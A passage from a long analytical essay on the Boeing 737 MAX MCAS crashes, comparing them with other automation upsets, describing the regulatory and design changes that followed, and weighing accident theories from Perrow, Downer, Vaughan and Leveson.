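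Both explanations may be right. Corrupted data could have made one computer send a wrong command before the aircraft detected the fault and switched to the other computer. The switchover would then be a result of the fault, and the time it took would explain why the movement lasted several seconds. Events happened in the same order on Qantas 72, where the computers changed over about two seconds after the nose dropped. The explanation remains a guess, because the NTSB's preliminary report does not give a probable cause.

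The ATSB had also considered radiation in the Qantas investigation, but did not have enough evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip in the air data unit. It warned in 2011 that certification rules did not specifically require protecting aircraft electronics against such strikes, and that the risk was growing as chips got smaller.

### The flights side by side

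The table compares the five cases with the two MAX crashes.

| Flight | Independent inputs | Size and repetition of the action | What crews had been told | How the crew could stop it | Height and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 (both crashed) | One vane | Up to 2.5° of stabilizer each time, with no limit on the total | Lion Air: nothing. Ethiopian: a bulletin and a directive | Trim back fully, then cut power to the trim motor | Soon after take-off; about 9 and 4 minutes from first command to impact |
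| Qantas 72 | Three, but one could get past the filter | 10° of elevator for about 2 seconds; a smaller second drop | That the protections existed, but no procedure for this fault | Switch off one air data unit; the stick had no effect at first | 37,000 feet; lost 690 feet |
| Malaysia 124 | Six accelerometers in one unit, two of them faulty | Climb of several thousand feet under autopilot | No checklist | Disconnect the autopilot | Above 36,000 feet |
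| Lufthansa 1829 | Three vanes, two stuck | Continuous nose-down command | That the protection existed; a procedure came later | Switch off two air data units | 31,000 feet; lost 4,000 feet in about a minute |
| Turkish 1951 (crashed) | One radio altimeter | Engines to idle, and back to idle after the crew added power | No procedure for this fault in flight | Disconnect the autothrottle and add power | Stall warning at 460 feet |
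| JetBlue 1230 | Two computers, with data corrupted inside one | One nose-down movement of 4 to 5 seconds | No warning reported | Nothing needed; the autopilot corrected it | 35,000 feet; lost about 100 feet |

All three crashes in the table involved a function that relied on one sensor, and all four survivable upsets involved systems with several. The extra sensors made such upsets rare but did not prevent these four. A second input would probably have prevented both MAX crashes, but extra sensors don't explain why the passengers on Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829 lived.

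Whether crews had been given a procedure matches the outcomes even less closely. The Qantas, Malaysian and Lufthansa pilots had no procedure for what happened to them, and they all landed. The Ethiopian pilots had one and crashed. The best evidence that telling pilots helps is the Qantas flight of December 2008, whose crew had instructions for a fault that had injured 119 people when an earlier crew had none. But this is only one flight, and most spikes never got through the filter, so the crew might have been safe anyway.

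The pilots who survived were no better able to override the automation than the MAX pilots. The Qantas captain's stick had no effect for two seconds, and the Lufthansa pilots struggled against a command they could not cancel with their controls. The MAX pilots could stop MCAS at any moment with a thumb switch, but it could activate again five seconds after they released the switch.

### Height, and what the automation leaves behind

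Altitude best fits the difference in outcomes. All four upsets at cruising altitude were survivable, and all three crashes began at low altitude. The Lufthansa pilots lost 4,000 feet before they recovered, and Ethiopian 302 was less than 1,500 feet above the runway when MCAS first acted. Even pilots who eventually respond correctly need enough altitude to make mistakes first.

The evidence is thin, though. One low flight survived the same fault as the MAX crashes, Lion Air's on 28 October 2018, which makes eight flights, four high and four low. If the three crashes had fallen among the eight at random, the chance of all three being low would be

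4 / 56 ≈ 7%

This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparison covers five features. If the features are unrelated, the probability of finding at least one match this good by luck is about 30 percent. The flights are also not independent, since three of the eight had the same fault in the same model. Adding the Turkish aircraft's two earlier landings, in which the fault also occurred at low altitude and the aircraft landed safely, raises the probability of a match this good on this one feature from 7 to 17 percent. Investigators know about those landings only because the aircraft crashed soon afterwards and they read its recorder. Other crews have presumably dealt with similar faults near the ground without anyone writing a report, so the known cases make faults at low altitude look more deadly than they are.

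The argument that altitude matters therefore rests more on physics than on the number of cases. An aircraft can survive a 690-foot drop that starts at 37,000 feet, but it would hit the ground if the same drop started at 500 feet.

Designers also partly determine how high an aircraft will be when its automation acts on false data. Airbus restricted the A330's protections near the ground, and the frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829 triggered its protection only because the aircraft was flying fast and high. Boeing's 2016 redesign instead extended MCAS to the low speeds at which airliners climb after takeoff.

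Another difference, not among the five features, is whether the effect of a false command lasts after the command ends, and it may matter almost as much. The Qantas, Lufthansa and JetBlue computers moved the elevators, which return to where the pilot wants them as soon as the false command ends. MCAS moved the stabilizer, which stays where it is until someone moves it back. The Turkish autothrottle also had a lasting effect, because the lost speed did not come back when the crew pushed the throttles forward. In these crashes, switching off the automation was not enough to recover, and the crew also needed height, time or strength. I would treat this pattern with caution because I found it in the same few accidents it is meant to explain, but it also fits the Perpignan crash, where the stabilizer was still fully nose-up when the crew tried to recover.

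## What was changed in the aircraft and in the rules

The 737 MAX returned to service in November 2020 under conditions set out in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). The FAA had received about 230 comments on its draft, including some from pilots' unions, airlines, foreign regulators and the families of people killed on Ethiopian 302. Most of the changes it ordered correspond to something that went wrong on the accident flights.

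| Change | What it corrects |
|---|---|
| MCAS needs readings from both vanes and shuts down if they disagree | One bad vane could set off MCAS |
| MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high | MCAS started again five seconds after each correction |
| MCAS can move the stabilizer only so far that the column can still control the nose | Several movements added up until the elevators could not counter them |
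| The two flight control computers check themselves and each other | Nothing on the accident flights, where the computers worked as designed |
| The angle-of-attack disagree alert works on every aircraft | No message pointed the crews or the engineers to the vane |
| Revised checklists | The runaway checklist did not match what MCAS did |
| Simulator training | No crew had practiced a false activation |
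| A test of the vanes and a check flight before each stored aircraft returns | Lion Air's replacement vane was miscalibrated |

Boeing also had to separate some of the wiring for the stabilizer trim, which had played no part in either crash.

### The repaired MCAS

The new software compares the two angle-of-attack vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers turn off MCAS and the rest of the speed trim system for the rest of the flight, and mechanics have to repair the fault before the next one. This check alone would have kept MCAS from acting on either accident flight, since the vanes differed by about 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and by almost 60 on Ethiopian 302.

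When two readings disagree, a computer can tell that one is wrong but not which one. The families and the British Airline Pilots Association therefore asked for a third source of readings, so that MCAS could keep working after a failure. The FAA refused because the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS. Under its rules, a function must survive a single failure only if the aircraft needs that function to land safely.

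Some faults can still get past the comparison. A vane that reads 5 degrees too high stays within the limit, and a reading that swings up and down might never differ for long enough. Boeing added a second filter for swinging readings, and the FAA tested both cases and found them safe. If an electrical fault makes one vane's signal invalid, MCAS also carries on with the other vane for the rest of the flight. The FAA called a false reading from the second vane on the same flight extremely improbable. Suppose that a vane's circuit fails once in 10,000 hours, which is probably pessimistic, and that the other vane gives a false high reading 1.8 times in a million hours, the rate estimated earlier. The chance of both in the same hour is then

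10⁻⁴ × 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

which is within the limit for a catastrophic failure.

The other two restrictions on MCAS would matter in these cases. After one activation, MCAS cannot act again until the angle-of-attack reading has dropped well below the threshold, which never happens if the reading is stuck high. The pilot's thumb switches no longer reset MCAS. Pulling the column still does not stop an MCAS movement, but the single movement is now small enough for the pilots to control the nose with the column alone, without trimming.

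The checks between the computers address a problem found during the repair. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a fault inside a flight control computer could also drive the stabilizer nose-down. Previously, nothing checked the commands of the computer in charge. The second computer now compares those commands with its own and stops a wrong one, whether it comes from MCAS or another trim function.

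### Alerts, checklists and training

The disagree alert kept its old threshold of 10 degrees, so a difference between 5.5 and 10 degrees turns off MCAS without setting off the alert. The crew sees a caution light for the speed trim system instead.

Several commenters also wanted a light or a spoken message whenever MCAS acts. The FAA replied that pilots can see and hear the trim wheels turning, and that another signal might distract them when they are close to a stall. Boeing had made the same assumption about the trim wheels in its original safety assessment, but the Lion Air crews either took minutes to work out why the wheels were turning or never did. Relying on the wheels is more acceptable now because MCAS can no longer repeat a false activation that pilots miss, but the wheels still don't help a pilot tell a correct activation from a false one.

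The new runaway stabilizer checklist applies to continuous movement and also to movement that is wrong for the flight conditions. It tells the crew to relieve the force on the column with the electric trim before using the cutout switches, a step the FAA had mentioned only in a note in 2018. This addresses the most harmful mistake the Ethiopian pilots made, which was cutting power to the electric trim while the stabilizer was still 2.3 units out of position.

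In September 2020 the FAA and regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the checklists and the proposed training with airline pilots of varying experience, whereas Boeing had relied on its test pilots. The regulators concluded that every MAX pilot needed ground lessons and sessions in a full flight simulator. Less than two years earlier, Boeing had proposed that pilots read about MCAS and take no test.

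### What Canada and Europe wanted in addition

The fix kept a faulty angle-of-attack vane from activating MCAS, but the vane could still cause a false stall warning and wrong speed and altitude readings. On Ethiopian 302, those effects began more than a minute before MCAS activated. The FAA's argument that the MAX can fly without MCAS does not address these effects.

Canada's regulator was concerned that the stick shaker's noise and vibration would make the aircraft harder to fly safely. It required a switch to turn off a false warning, according to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026).

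In November 2020 the European regulator, EASA (2020), proposed its own directive, which referred to the FAA's. The final version, in January 2021, required largely the same changes to the aircraft as the FAA's, but it also let crews silence a false stick shaker and barred them from using the autopilot on some high-precision approaches. EASA also wanted a further source of angle-of-attack data, such as a computer estimate based on other measurements. Patrick Ky, its director at the time, said in October 2020 that this would take 20 to 24 months to develop and would appear first on the MAX 10, the longest version.

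It took six years. Boeing calls the result the enhanced angle-of-attack system. It consists of five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as it should in a given phase of flight, and Boeing describes three of them:

1. As the nose comes up for take-off, the vane should briefly swing to a high angle.
2. Once the aircraft is fast enough, the vane should read close to zero.
3. A vane that jumps to a very high angle and loses the current to its heater has probably hit something.

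The software blocks a reading that fails a check or replaces it with a default value. It also shows the pilots an "AOA FAIL" alert that identifies the affected vane as left or right, which the disagree alert cannot do.

The second check should catch a vane that reads 21 degrees too high, as on Lion Air 610. The third matches the sudden jump and the heater warning on Ethiopian 302. This system stops the false reading before it reaches the instruments and the stall warning, which the 2020 repair did not. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and said that the monitors would have caught every vane failure in them. That is encouraging, but it is Boeing's account of its own product, and it concerns failures the engineers already knew about. Airbus's filter on the A330 also handled every kind of false reading its engineers had considered, but it failed on Qantas 72, when it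 received a kind they had not. Boeing's description does not include a third vane or any independent measurement, so the system meets the aim of the European request more than its wording.

Airlines do not yet have to install the enhanced system. In 2020 the US Congress barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, which would have required a costly redesign of the 737 cockpit. In December 2022 Congress waived the deadline for the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, in return for later improvements to the whole fleet, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. Under the terms described in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), all MAX aircraft need the enhanced system, or an equivalent, and a way to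 shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. New aircraft must have both from one year after the MAX 10 is certified, and aircraft already in service from three years after.

The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, so the deadlines are October 2027 and October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. The second deadline is more than ten years after the Ethiopian 302 crash. Because the deadlines were tied to the MAX 10, each delay to that model also let existing aircraft fly longer without the improvements.

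### The 2020 Act

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. Its most direct response to MCAS is a duty to disclose safety-critical information. Whatever work the FAA has delegated, a manufacturer has to tell the agency about:

- any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a function needed to control the aircraft or changes its flight path or speed, including how the system can fail
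- the autopilot and autothrottle
- any failure the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- the safety assessments for these systems

The first item describes MCAS, and the fourth describes the reason it existed. The manufacturer must also report later changes, such as the redesign of March 2016. The pilots' manuals must explain how any system covered by the first item works and what to do when it goes wrong. This rule would have barred Boeing from removing MCAS from the manual, even with the FAA's agreement.

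The first item applies regardless of the manufacturer's hazard rating. Boeing mistakenly rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which is less severe than hazardous or catastrophic. A duty limited to those two higher ratings would not have covered the failure, so it would not have exposed the mistake.

A manufacturer that knowingly withholds information can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $150 million Boeing stood to owe Southwest if the FAA required simulator training. The penalty is harsher for individuals. A pilot who knowingly makes a false statement to the FAA about these systems on a manufacturer's behalf loses the license needed to captain an airliner.

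The Act also bars the FAA from delegating approval of a design feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, or review of its safety assessment, until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. Routine tasks are exempt. Had this applied to the MAX, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second reaction time before delegating MCAS to Boeing. The limit depends on how severe a failure is judged to be, and Boeing had rated a false activation in a steep turn as hazardous, which should have been enough to trigger it.

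The law also requires the FAA to approve each new employee a manufacturer picks to act on the FAA's behalf, and it forbids managers to interfere with these employees' work. It kept the system of delegation. The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026 and said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). It also required changes to the flight-control software and the alerts. Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that the MAX 10 was the first airliner certified under the full Act, which added requirements to document safety assessments and evaluate human factors.

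After the crashes, the FAA took over from Boeing the job of issuing the airworthiness certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe and matches the approved design, and they would not have revealed a flaw in the design. The FAA (2025) let Boeing issue some of them again from September 2025, in alternating weeks. Inspections by the FAA and Boeing found similar quality problems over eight months, so the FAA (2026) returned the job to Boeing in July 2026.

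### The 2024 rule on safety assessments

In August 2024 the FAA finished revising its safety assessment rules, as an advisory group had recommended in 2001. The new rule, *System Safety Assessments*, replaces several standards with one for flight controls, engines and other systems. It puts the ban on catastrophic single failures into the regulation itself. The FAA also replaced its guidance from 1988.

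The rule also covers hidden failures, which can go unnoticed for many flights until a second failure makes them dangerous. The failed accelerometer on the Malaysia Airlines 777 was one example. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical. If a hidden failure and one other failure could together destroy an aircraft, the probability that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000, and the other failure must also be rare.

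On its own, the 2024 rule would probably not have stopped the original MCAS. Its ban on single failures applies only to failures rated as catastrophic, and Boeing had rated this one lower. Its provisions on hidden failures would not have applied either, because a bad vane was not a hidden failure. In the 2020 Act, Congress told the FAA to require realistic pilot response times in safety assessments, but the 2024 rule sets none. The Act's check on assumptions about how pilots respond is therefore more important than the rule for preventing another system like MCAS.

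### The 2026 software fault and the MAX 10

In August 2026, the month the FAA certified the MAX 7, Boeing found a fault in the MAX's flight management computer, according to American Machinist's *Boeing 737 MAX Faces a New Software Issue*. The fault affects vertical navigation, which guides the aircraft's height along a programmed route. If a crew abandons a landing and changes the route, vertical navigation can shut off as they prepare to land again. The autopilot then falls back to a simpler mode, which gives the pilots more to do at a busy moment.

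The fault is in versions 14 and 14.1 of the software, which not all MAX aircraft use. Boeing said it had reminded airlines of the existing procedures and was working on new software. In late September Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said the agency would delay certifying the MAX 10 until it was satisfied that the fault was not a safety problem. The MAX 7 had already been certified with the affected software.

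On 2 October an FAA review board decided the fault did not endanger safety. The agency gave two reasons, that pilots keep full control and that "the indications to the flight crew are clear and unambiguous" (Versprille, 2026, *FAA panel finds Boeing 737 Max software glitch poses no safety risk*). Boeing was to send airlines a bulletin on restoring the function, and the FAA planned a notice to make sure US airlines and foreign regulators knew about it. Neither measure takes the software out of service, unlike the A320 recall of 2025. Southwest, United, American and Alaska said none of their aircraft used the affected versions, and United was refusing to accept new aircraft that had them.

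The FAA had also relied on pilots in December 2018, when it kept the MAX flying. But MCAS moved the stabilizer against the pilots and gave no indication of its own. The 2026 fault removes a convenience that the crew can fly the approach without. A function that stops working can still be dangerous near the ground if nobody notices, as when frozen sensors on the A320 near Perpignan kept its low-speed protection from working. The FAA's decision therefore depends mostly on its second reason, the clear indications.

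Some people in the industry remain concerned about the extra work for pilots just before landing, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Boeing’s 737 MAX software issue not a safety risk, but concerns linger* (2026). The FAA certified the MAX 10 five days after that report and 18 days after the board's decision. Boeing has 1,555 orders for it and expects to deliver the first within months.

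## System accident, or failure of certification and disclosure?

By Perrow's definitions, the two MAX crashes were not system accidents, although they must have felt like it to the crews. In each, one bad vane set off a string of alarms that nobody on board could connect. But that one failure was enough to start the fatal sequence, and Boeing had identified the hazard before airlines received the aircraft. Researchers have offered several other explanations, which differ mainly over whether Boeing and the FAA made avoidable mistakes or acted on beliefs that looked reasonable at the time.

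### The cockpit as a complex system

Perrow's entry *Accidents, Normal* lists features that make a system complex in his sense. At least five were present on the accident flights.

| Perrow's feature | On the accident flights |
|---|---|
| Common-mode connections, where one part serves several functions | The left vane fed the stall warning, the speed and altitude displays, the elevator feel system and MCAS |
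| Indirect information | A wrong angle of attack appeared to the crew as a wrong speed |
| Feedback loops | Pulling the column made the hand wheel stiffer, so the crew could not trim and had to keep pulling |
| Multiple, interacting controls | The column, thumb switches, flaps, autopilot and cutout switches each affected MCAS differently |
| Limited understanding | The Lion Air crews had never heard of MCAS |

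Tight coupling is harder to establish. MCAS reactivated five seconds after each correction, which left little time to think. But the captain of Lion Air 610 countered it for six minutes, and the aircraft had several ways of stopping it that he didn't know about.

In *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair*, the computer scientists Bergstra and Burgess (2019) come closest to arguing that the crashes were system accidents. They describe the MAX as a case of what software engineers call feature interaction, in which functions that are harmless separately cause trouble together. Their six features include the repeated trimming, the reliance on one vane, and the loss of the older 737's ability to stop a runaway by pulling the column. They add that the MAX's trim wheel is slightly smaller than the NG's, which saves cockpit space but makes the wheel harder to turn.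 Most of these choices had a sensible purpose, and if none was reckless, it makes sense to blame the combination.

The argument has two weak points. Bergstra and Burgess treat the missing alert for disagreeing vanes as a deliberate choice to spare pilots from information overload, but Boeing has said it was a software error. They also concede that the central flaw was easy to find. Two vanes supplied data and MCAS accepted only one, which they call "an immediate red flag" for anyone who had listed which parts send data and which use it.

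Travis, a pilot for thirty years and a software developer for over forty, also writes of a "normal failure" in *The Case of the 737 MAX*. He attributes it to the different costs and philosophies of hardware and software. Those differences explain why the engineers chose their solution, but the engineers could have chosen a different one.

### One failure and a short sequence

A system accident requires two or more failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated. On Ethiopian 302, the angle-of-attack vane was the only equipment that failed before MCAS activated. The computer used the vane's reading, the motor ran, and the stabilizer moved, all as Boeing had designed them to. Perrow would call this a linear sequence.

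Lion Air 610 looks more like a chain of small failures. A repair shop miscalibrated the vane, the check after installation missed the error or never took place, and the previous captain left the most important facts out of the log. These failures explain how a bad vane was installed and stayed on the aircraft, but its effect in flight was the same as on Ethiopian 302, where none of them had occurred.

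The sociologist John Downer, in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), draws a further test from Perrow's theory. If an accident needs a billion-to-one coincidence of trivial faults, the same coincidence should almost never recur. The Three Mile Island plant could run unchanged for ten thousand years without repeating the accident of 1979. MCAS, by contrast, acted on a false reading on three flights within five months.

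Downer applies the test to two failures of the DC-10 airliner's cargo door, which Perrow had included among his normal accidents. The door burst open in flight over Ontario in 1972, and the crew landed safely. It happened again near Paris in 1974, and 346 people died. Downer points out that the latch was a single point of failure, so these were component-failure accidents. The MAX record is similar, and there too the crew survived the first failure.

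Boeing also cannot claim that the sequence was unforeseen. Its safety assessment listed a false MCAS activation that moved the stabilizer to MCAS's limit, and in June 2016 an employee described how repeated activations could leave the aircraft badly out of trim.

Nobody at Boeing had examined a false MCAS activation in a cockpit already full of other alarms set off by the same vane. The best remaining argument for a system accident is that this interaction was unanticipated. But Perrow reserved that term for accidents that careful people could not have prevented, and Boeing could have found the interaction by feeding a false angle of attack into its simulator. Bergstra and Burgess note that the Lion Air scenario, which the tests during development had missed, could be reproduced in simulators afterward.

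That leaves Perrow's other category, the component-failure accident, which fits awkwardly because MCAS itself did not break. *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* (Appicharla, 2023) quotes two software specialists, Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor, who concluded that the software "implemented its requirements correctly" and that the requirements were wrong. But Perrow counts design and procedures, as well as equipment and operators, among the parts of a system that can fail. The MAX crashes were therefore component-failure accidents in which the worst failure was in the design, though the label does not explain why Boeing chose that design or why the FAA approved it.

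### Perrow on executives and regulators

Perrow thought ordinary component failures could be prevented, so he had to explain why they still happen in systems that can kill hundreds of people. *Accidents, Normal* gives three reasons, and two of them apply to the MAX. One is that companies are under pressure to produce. In a true system accident, this pressure is absent and "no one did anything seriously wrong". Boeing's promise to Southwest of $1 million per aircraft and its insistence on Level B training are hard to reconcile with that description.

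Perrow also thought that accident investigators often have an interest in the result, and that they blame operators first because new training is cheaper than a new design. According to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024), Boeing's first response to the Lion Air crash focused on the airline's maintenance and suggested that the pilots were at fault. This was partly true, since Indonesian investigators later criticized both, but every MAX in service had the design flaw. Perrow's third reason, that insurers and others pass the cost of accidents on to the public, has no obvious counterpart here.

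Perrow came to put more weight on such explanations. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he recalls that he usually explained organizations by who holds power in them, and that Three Mile Island struck him as an exception. When others applied his theory to the 2008 financial crisis, he objected in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010). He agreed that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but blamed the people who had knowingly exposed their firms, clients and society to great risks. After Fukushima, Perrow (2011) wrote that industries resist regulation and often capture the regulator. He cited Japan, where the nuclear safety agency answered to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Understanding Society's *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019) describes his view that government bodies meant to protect the public are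 especially likely to fail.

Perrow would probably have grouped the MAX with the financial crisis, but the match is imperfect. He thought the bankers knew how dangerous their bets were. No one has shown that Boeing's managers knew MCAS could bring down an airliner, and the two who ran the program told House investigators that they had not heard of the ten-second simulator result. The record does show that people at Boeing knew about the hazard, underrated it, and had commercial reasons not to look harder.

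### A reasonable belief that proved false

Downer offers a more sympathetic way to understand mistakes of this kind. He defines an epistemic accident as one caused by a technical assumption that turns out to be wrong, although engineers had good reasons to hold it. No test can reproduce everything about the real world, so engineers have to decide what matters, using the same theories they are trying to test.

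His main example is an older Boeing 737. In April 1988 Aloha Airlines flight 243 was at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when 18 feet (5.5 m) of its cabin roof tore off, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had tested half a fuselage by pressurizing it 150,000 times, twice the intended life of the aircraft, and found no major cracks. But the test fuselage was new, well bonded and dry. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew in salty air, and water had seeped between badly bonded sheets of metal. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined into one that was too long for the structure to contain. Engineers had believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them before the structure failed.

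Boeing's belief that pilots would correct MCAS within seconds is similar in several ways. It was common in the industry and came from official guidance. Boeing tested it, but under conditions that differed from real flights in the way that mattered most. Downer expects epistemic accidents in innovative designs, and MCAS was an unusual use of the stabilizer. He also expects these accidents to recur until engineers learn from them and correct the belief, as happened with the MAX.

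The question is whether the belief was reasonable. Downer argues in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019) that tests are limited because an unlimited number of things might matter and engineers can control only some of them. That excuses engineers who leave out a factor nobody suspected. But Boeing's engineers knew that a high reading from the vane sets off the stick shaker, because that is what the vane had always been for. One of Boeing's test pilots had also taken more than ten seconds to respond. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer writes that the MAX disasters were "rooted in avoidable design shortcomings" and distinguishes them from the kind of accidents he studies.

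The two crashes also differ. Whether or not the four-second assumption was reasonable in 2016, it was not reasonable after the first crash on 29 October 2018, when the pilots responded to MCAS for minutes without stopping it. Downer accepts a similar distinction for Fukushima. He argues that the plant's sea defenses reflected the best earthquake science when engineers built them, but concedes that this argument is weaker if operators have to keep up with the science. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA decided that the software had to change, but they kept assuming that pilots would cope until it did.

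### Gradual drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and concluded that NASA had gradually come to accept warning signs that should have stopped the launch. She called this the normalization of deviance. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, describes a related process, drift into failure, in which competition and cost pressure move an organization toward an accident in small steps. Nobody notices a breakdown because people are doing what looks to them like ordinary work.

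Parts of the MAX story fit the description of a system accident. False readings from an angle-of-attack vane had been a tolerable nuisance on earlier 737s for decades, which may be why nobody reassessed them when MCAS began to depend on the vane. The three-second allowance for pilots to react dated from 1968 and remained in use even though cockpits had become very different. The FAA delegated more and more of the certification work as the project went on.

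Other parts do not look like drift. The engineers Vaughan studied saw damaged seals come back from one mission after another and grew used to them. Boeing had no such run of warnings before the first crash. The MAX had been in service for only 17 months, and the first known false activation of MCAS came on the same aircraft's previous flight, the evening before. Some important steps also have a date and a stated purpose. The employees who met in June 2013 to decide how to describe MCAS recorded that they wanted to avoid extra certification work and training, so they were aware of the choice they were making.

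The Understanding Society blog post *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure* applied the work of Perrow, Vaughan and the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins to the MAX in May 2019. It found signs that engineers had too little influence, executives had divided incentives, and the FAA deferred to Boeing's expertise. The analysis was presented as preliminary and relied on press reports, but the official inquiries later found evidence for much of this.

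### Control without an accurate picture

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. She maps everyone and everything that controls a hazard, from lawmakers and regulators to managers, engineers, operators and software. Each controller needs an up-to-date picture of what it controls and can act dangerously when that picture is wrong, even if nothing has broken.

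On the MAX, the same kind of error occurred at several levels:

- MCAS had a false angle of attack and no way to detect that it was false.
- The Lion Air pilots had a picture of the aircraft without MCAS in it.
- The FAA group that set their training had a picture of MCAS from before the redesign.
- Boeing's engineers had a picture of how pilots react that came from guidance and a few tests without alarms.

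This fits the MAX better than a search for broken parts does, and it shows that the same weakness, missing or outdated information, extended from the aircraft itself to the regulator. Appicharla uses a similar approach to criticize Daniels (2020) for explaining the crashes, in *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*, without the organizational decisions behind them. Daniels and Tudor blamed the requirements, which leads to better methods for writing requirements. Appicharla asks why the company's decisions produced those requirements, and draws on the psychologist James Reason's idea of latent failures, which are poor decisions by senior people that lie dormant until something on the front line exposes them.

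The weakness of Leveson's approach is that it fits almost any accident, since there is always a controller somewhere who did not know something. The method is good at finding things to repair, but it does not distinguish between information that was missing because of bad luck, carelessness or concealment. That distinction matters for the MAX because Boeing removed the pilots' information on purpose.

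### Regulatory capture

The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise. Perrow had described the same thing in the nuclear industry.

There is good evidence that the FAA was too close to Boeing. It let Boeing's employees approve much of the work, and the committee documented cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for instance over how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris. The evidence is thinner for MCAS, because the FAA's certification engineers mostly did not know enough about it to object. The FAA may have failed to ask about MCAS because it was too close to Boeing, but an independent agency with 24 engineers for five aircraft models might have missed it too.

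Capture explains the months after the first crash better. By then the FAA knew how MCAS worked and had estimated 15 further crashes if Boeing did not change the system, yet it relied on Boeing's view that pilots would handle a malfunction. But the inspector general found that FAA officials had followed their own process, so the process may have been as much at fault as any loyalty to Boeing.

### The time to recover and the time available

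None of these theories explains why one crew lived and two died. For that it helps to look at time. A crew survives a dangerous automatic action if

time to recognize + time to decide + time to act < time available

Pilots take longer to recognize a function that has been hidden from them, and they have less time to do so when its effect is strong and repeated. Either problem can be tolerable alone, because a crew can take several minutes to work out what a weak function is doing, and can manage a strong one if they identify it at once. MCAS was both strong and hidden from the Lion Air crews.

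Hidden authority resembles tight coupling because people can use slack only if they know it is there. In its summary of Perrow's book, AHRQ, a US government health research agency, describes a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a certain period once it starts. Lion Air 610 physically had plenty of slack, but the crew could not use it. They stopped MCAS by extending the flaps, then retracted them without knowing that the extension had stopped it.

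Perrow would probably count the operators' ignorance as complexity, since "limited understanding" is on his list of complex features. Hiding a function does make a system more complex to its operators, and the extra time they then need uses up whatever slack the system has. But Perrow treated complexity and coupling as properties of the system, which designers could reduce only by redesigning it. Boeing could have reduced the complexity that the Lion Air pilots faced by leaving an entry in a manual. This kind of complexity is not inherent in flying, so it cannot make an accident inevitable.

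The time available on the MAX depended on how much of each MCAS movement the pilot reversed. Suppose the stabilizer starts at 5 units and MCAS moves it 2.5 units at 0.27 units a second. The pilot starts trimming back at once, at 0.2 units a second, and MCAS acts again five seconds after the pilot stops.

| Share of each movement the pilot reverses | Time until the stabilizer reaches the end of its travel |
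|---|---|
| 10% | 33 seconds |
| 50% | 50 seconds |
| 80% | 2 minutes 11 seconds |
| 90% | 4 minutes 24 seconds |
| 100% | Never |

These figures are upper limits, because a crew would lose control before the stabilizer got that far. They also show how deceptive MCAS was. A pilot who reversed four-fifths of every movement would have lost control within about two minutes, but might reasonably have thought he was containing the problem.

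### Two crews that seem to contradict this

The Lion Air crew of 28 October landed safely even though they had never heard of MCAS. They took three to four minutes to use the cutout switches, and a crew that reversed only 80 percent of each MCAS trim movement would have run out of time before then. They reversed more than that, which gave them more time, and the off-duty pilot in the cockpit probably helped them recognize the problem sooner. Pilots could therefore survive an MCAS malfunction without knowing about the system, but this crew had help that most crews don't have.

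The Ethiopian crew is the harder case, since the FAA and Boeing had told airlines what to do, and the crew reached the switches in 38 seconds. They recognized the problem and decided quickly, but they cut power to the trim motor before they had fully trimmed the aircraft back. Trimming fully first would have brought their total response time to about 50 seconds. With the motor off, a correction that would have taken seconds depended on a hand wheel that the first officer could not turn, and it would now have taken longer than they had left.

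The pilots lacked practical knowledge about the order of the steps and about the manual trim wheel at high speed. This case shows that people need to know what state a function will leave them in, as well as that it exists and which switch turns it off.

After any crash, somebody can say that the crew needed more time than it had, so the inequality is useful only if engineers can measure both sides beforehand. On the MAX they could have. The time available follows from the software, as in the table, and simulator tests with a false vane reading and ordinary airline pilots would have given the time needed. Boeing used an assumed four seconds instead. The inequality also implies that a crew that fully reverses every MCAS movement should not lose the aircraft to MCAS. The captain of Lion Air 610 did this for six minutes and kept control. If he had lost the aircraft during those minutes, the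 explanation would be wrong. Still, three crews are too few to say how much of the difference came from knowledge and how much from the pilots themselves.

### Which single change would have prevented both crashes

The theories can be compared in one more way, by asking what Boeing, the airlines or the FAA would have had to do differently.

| Single change | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
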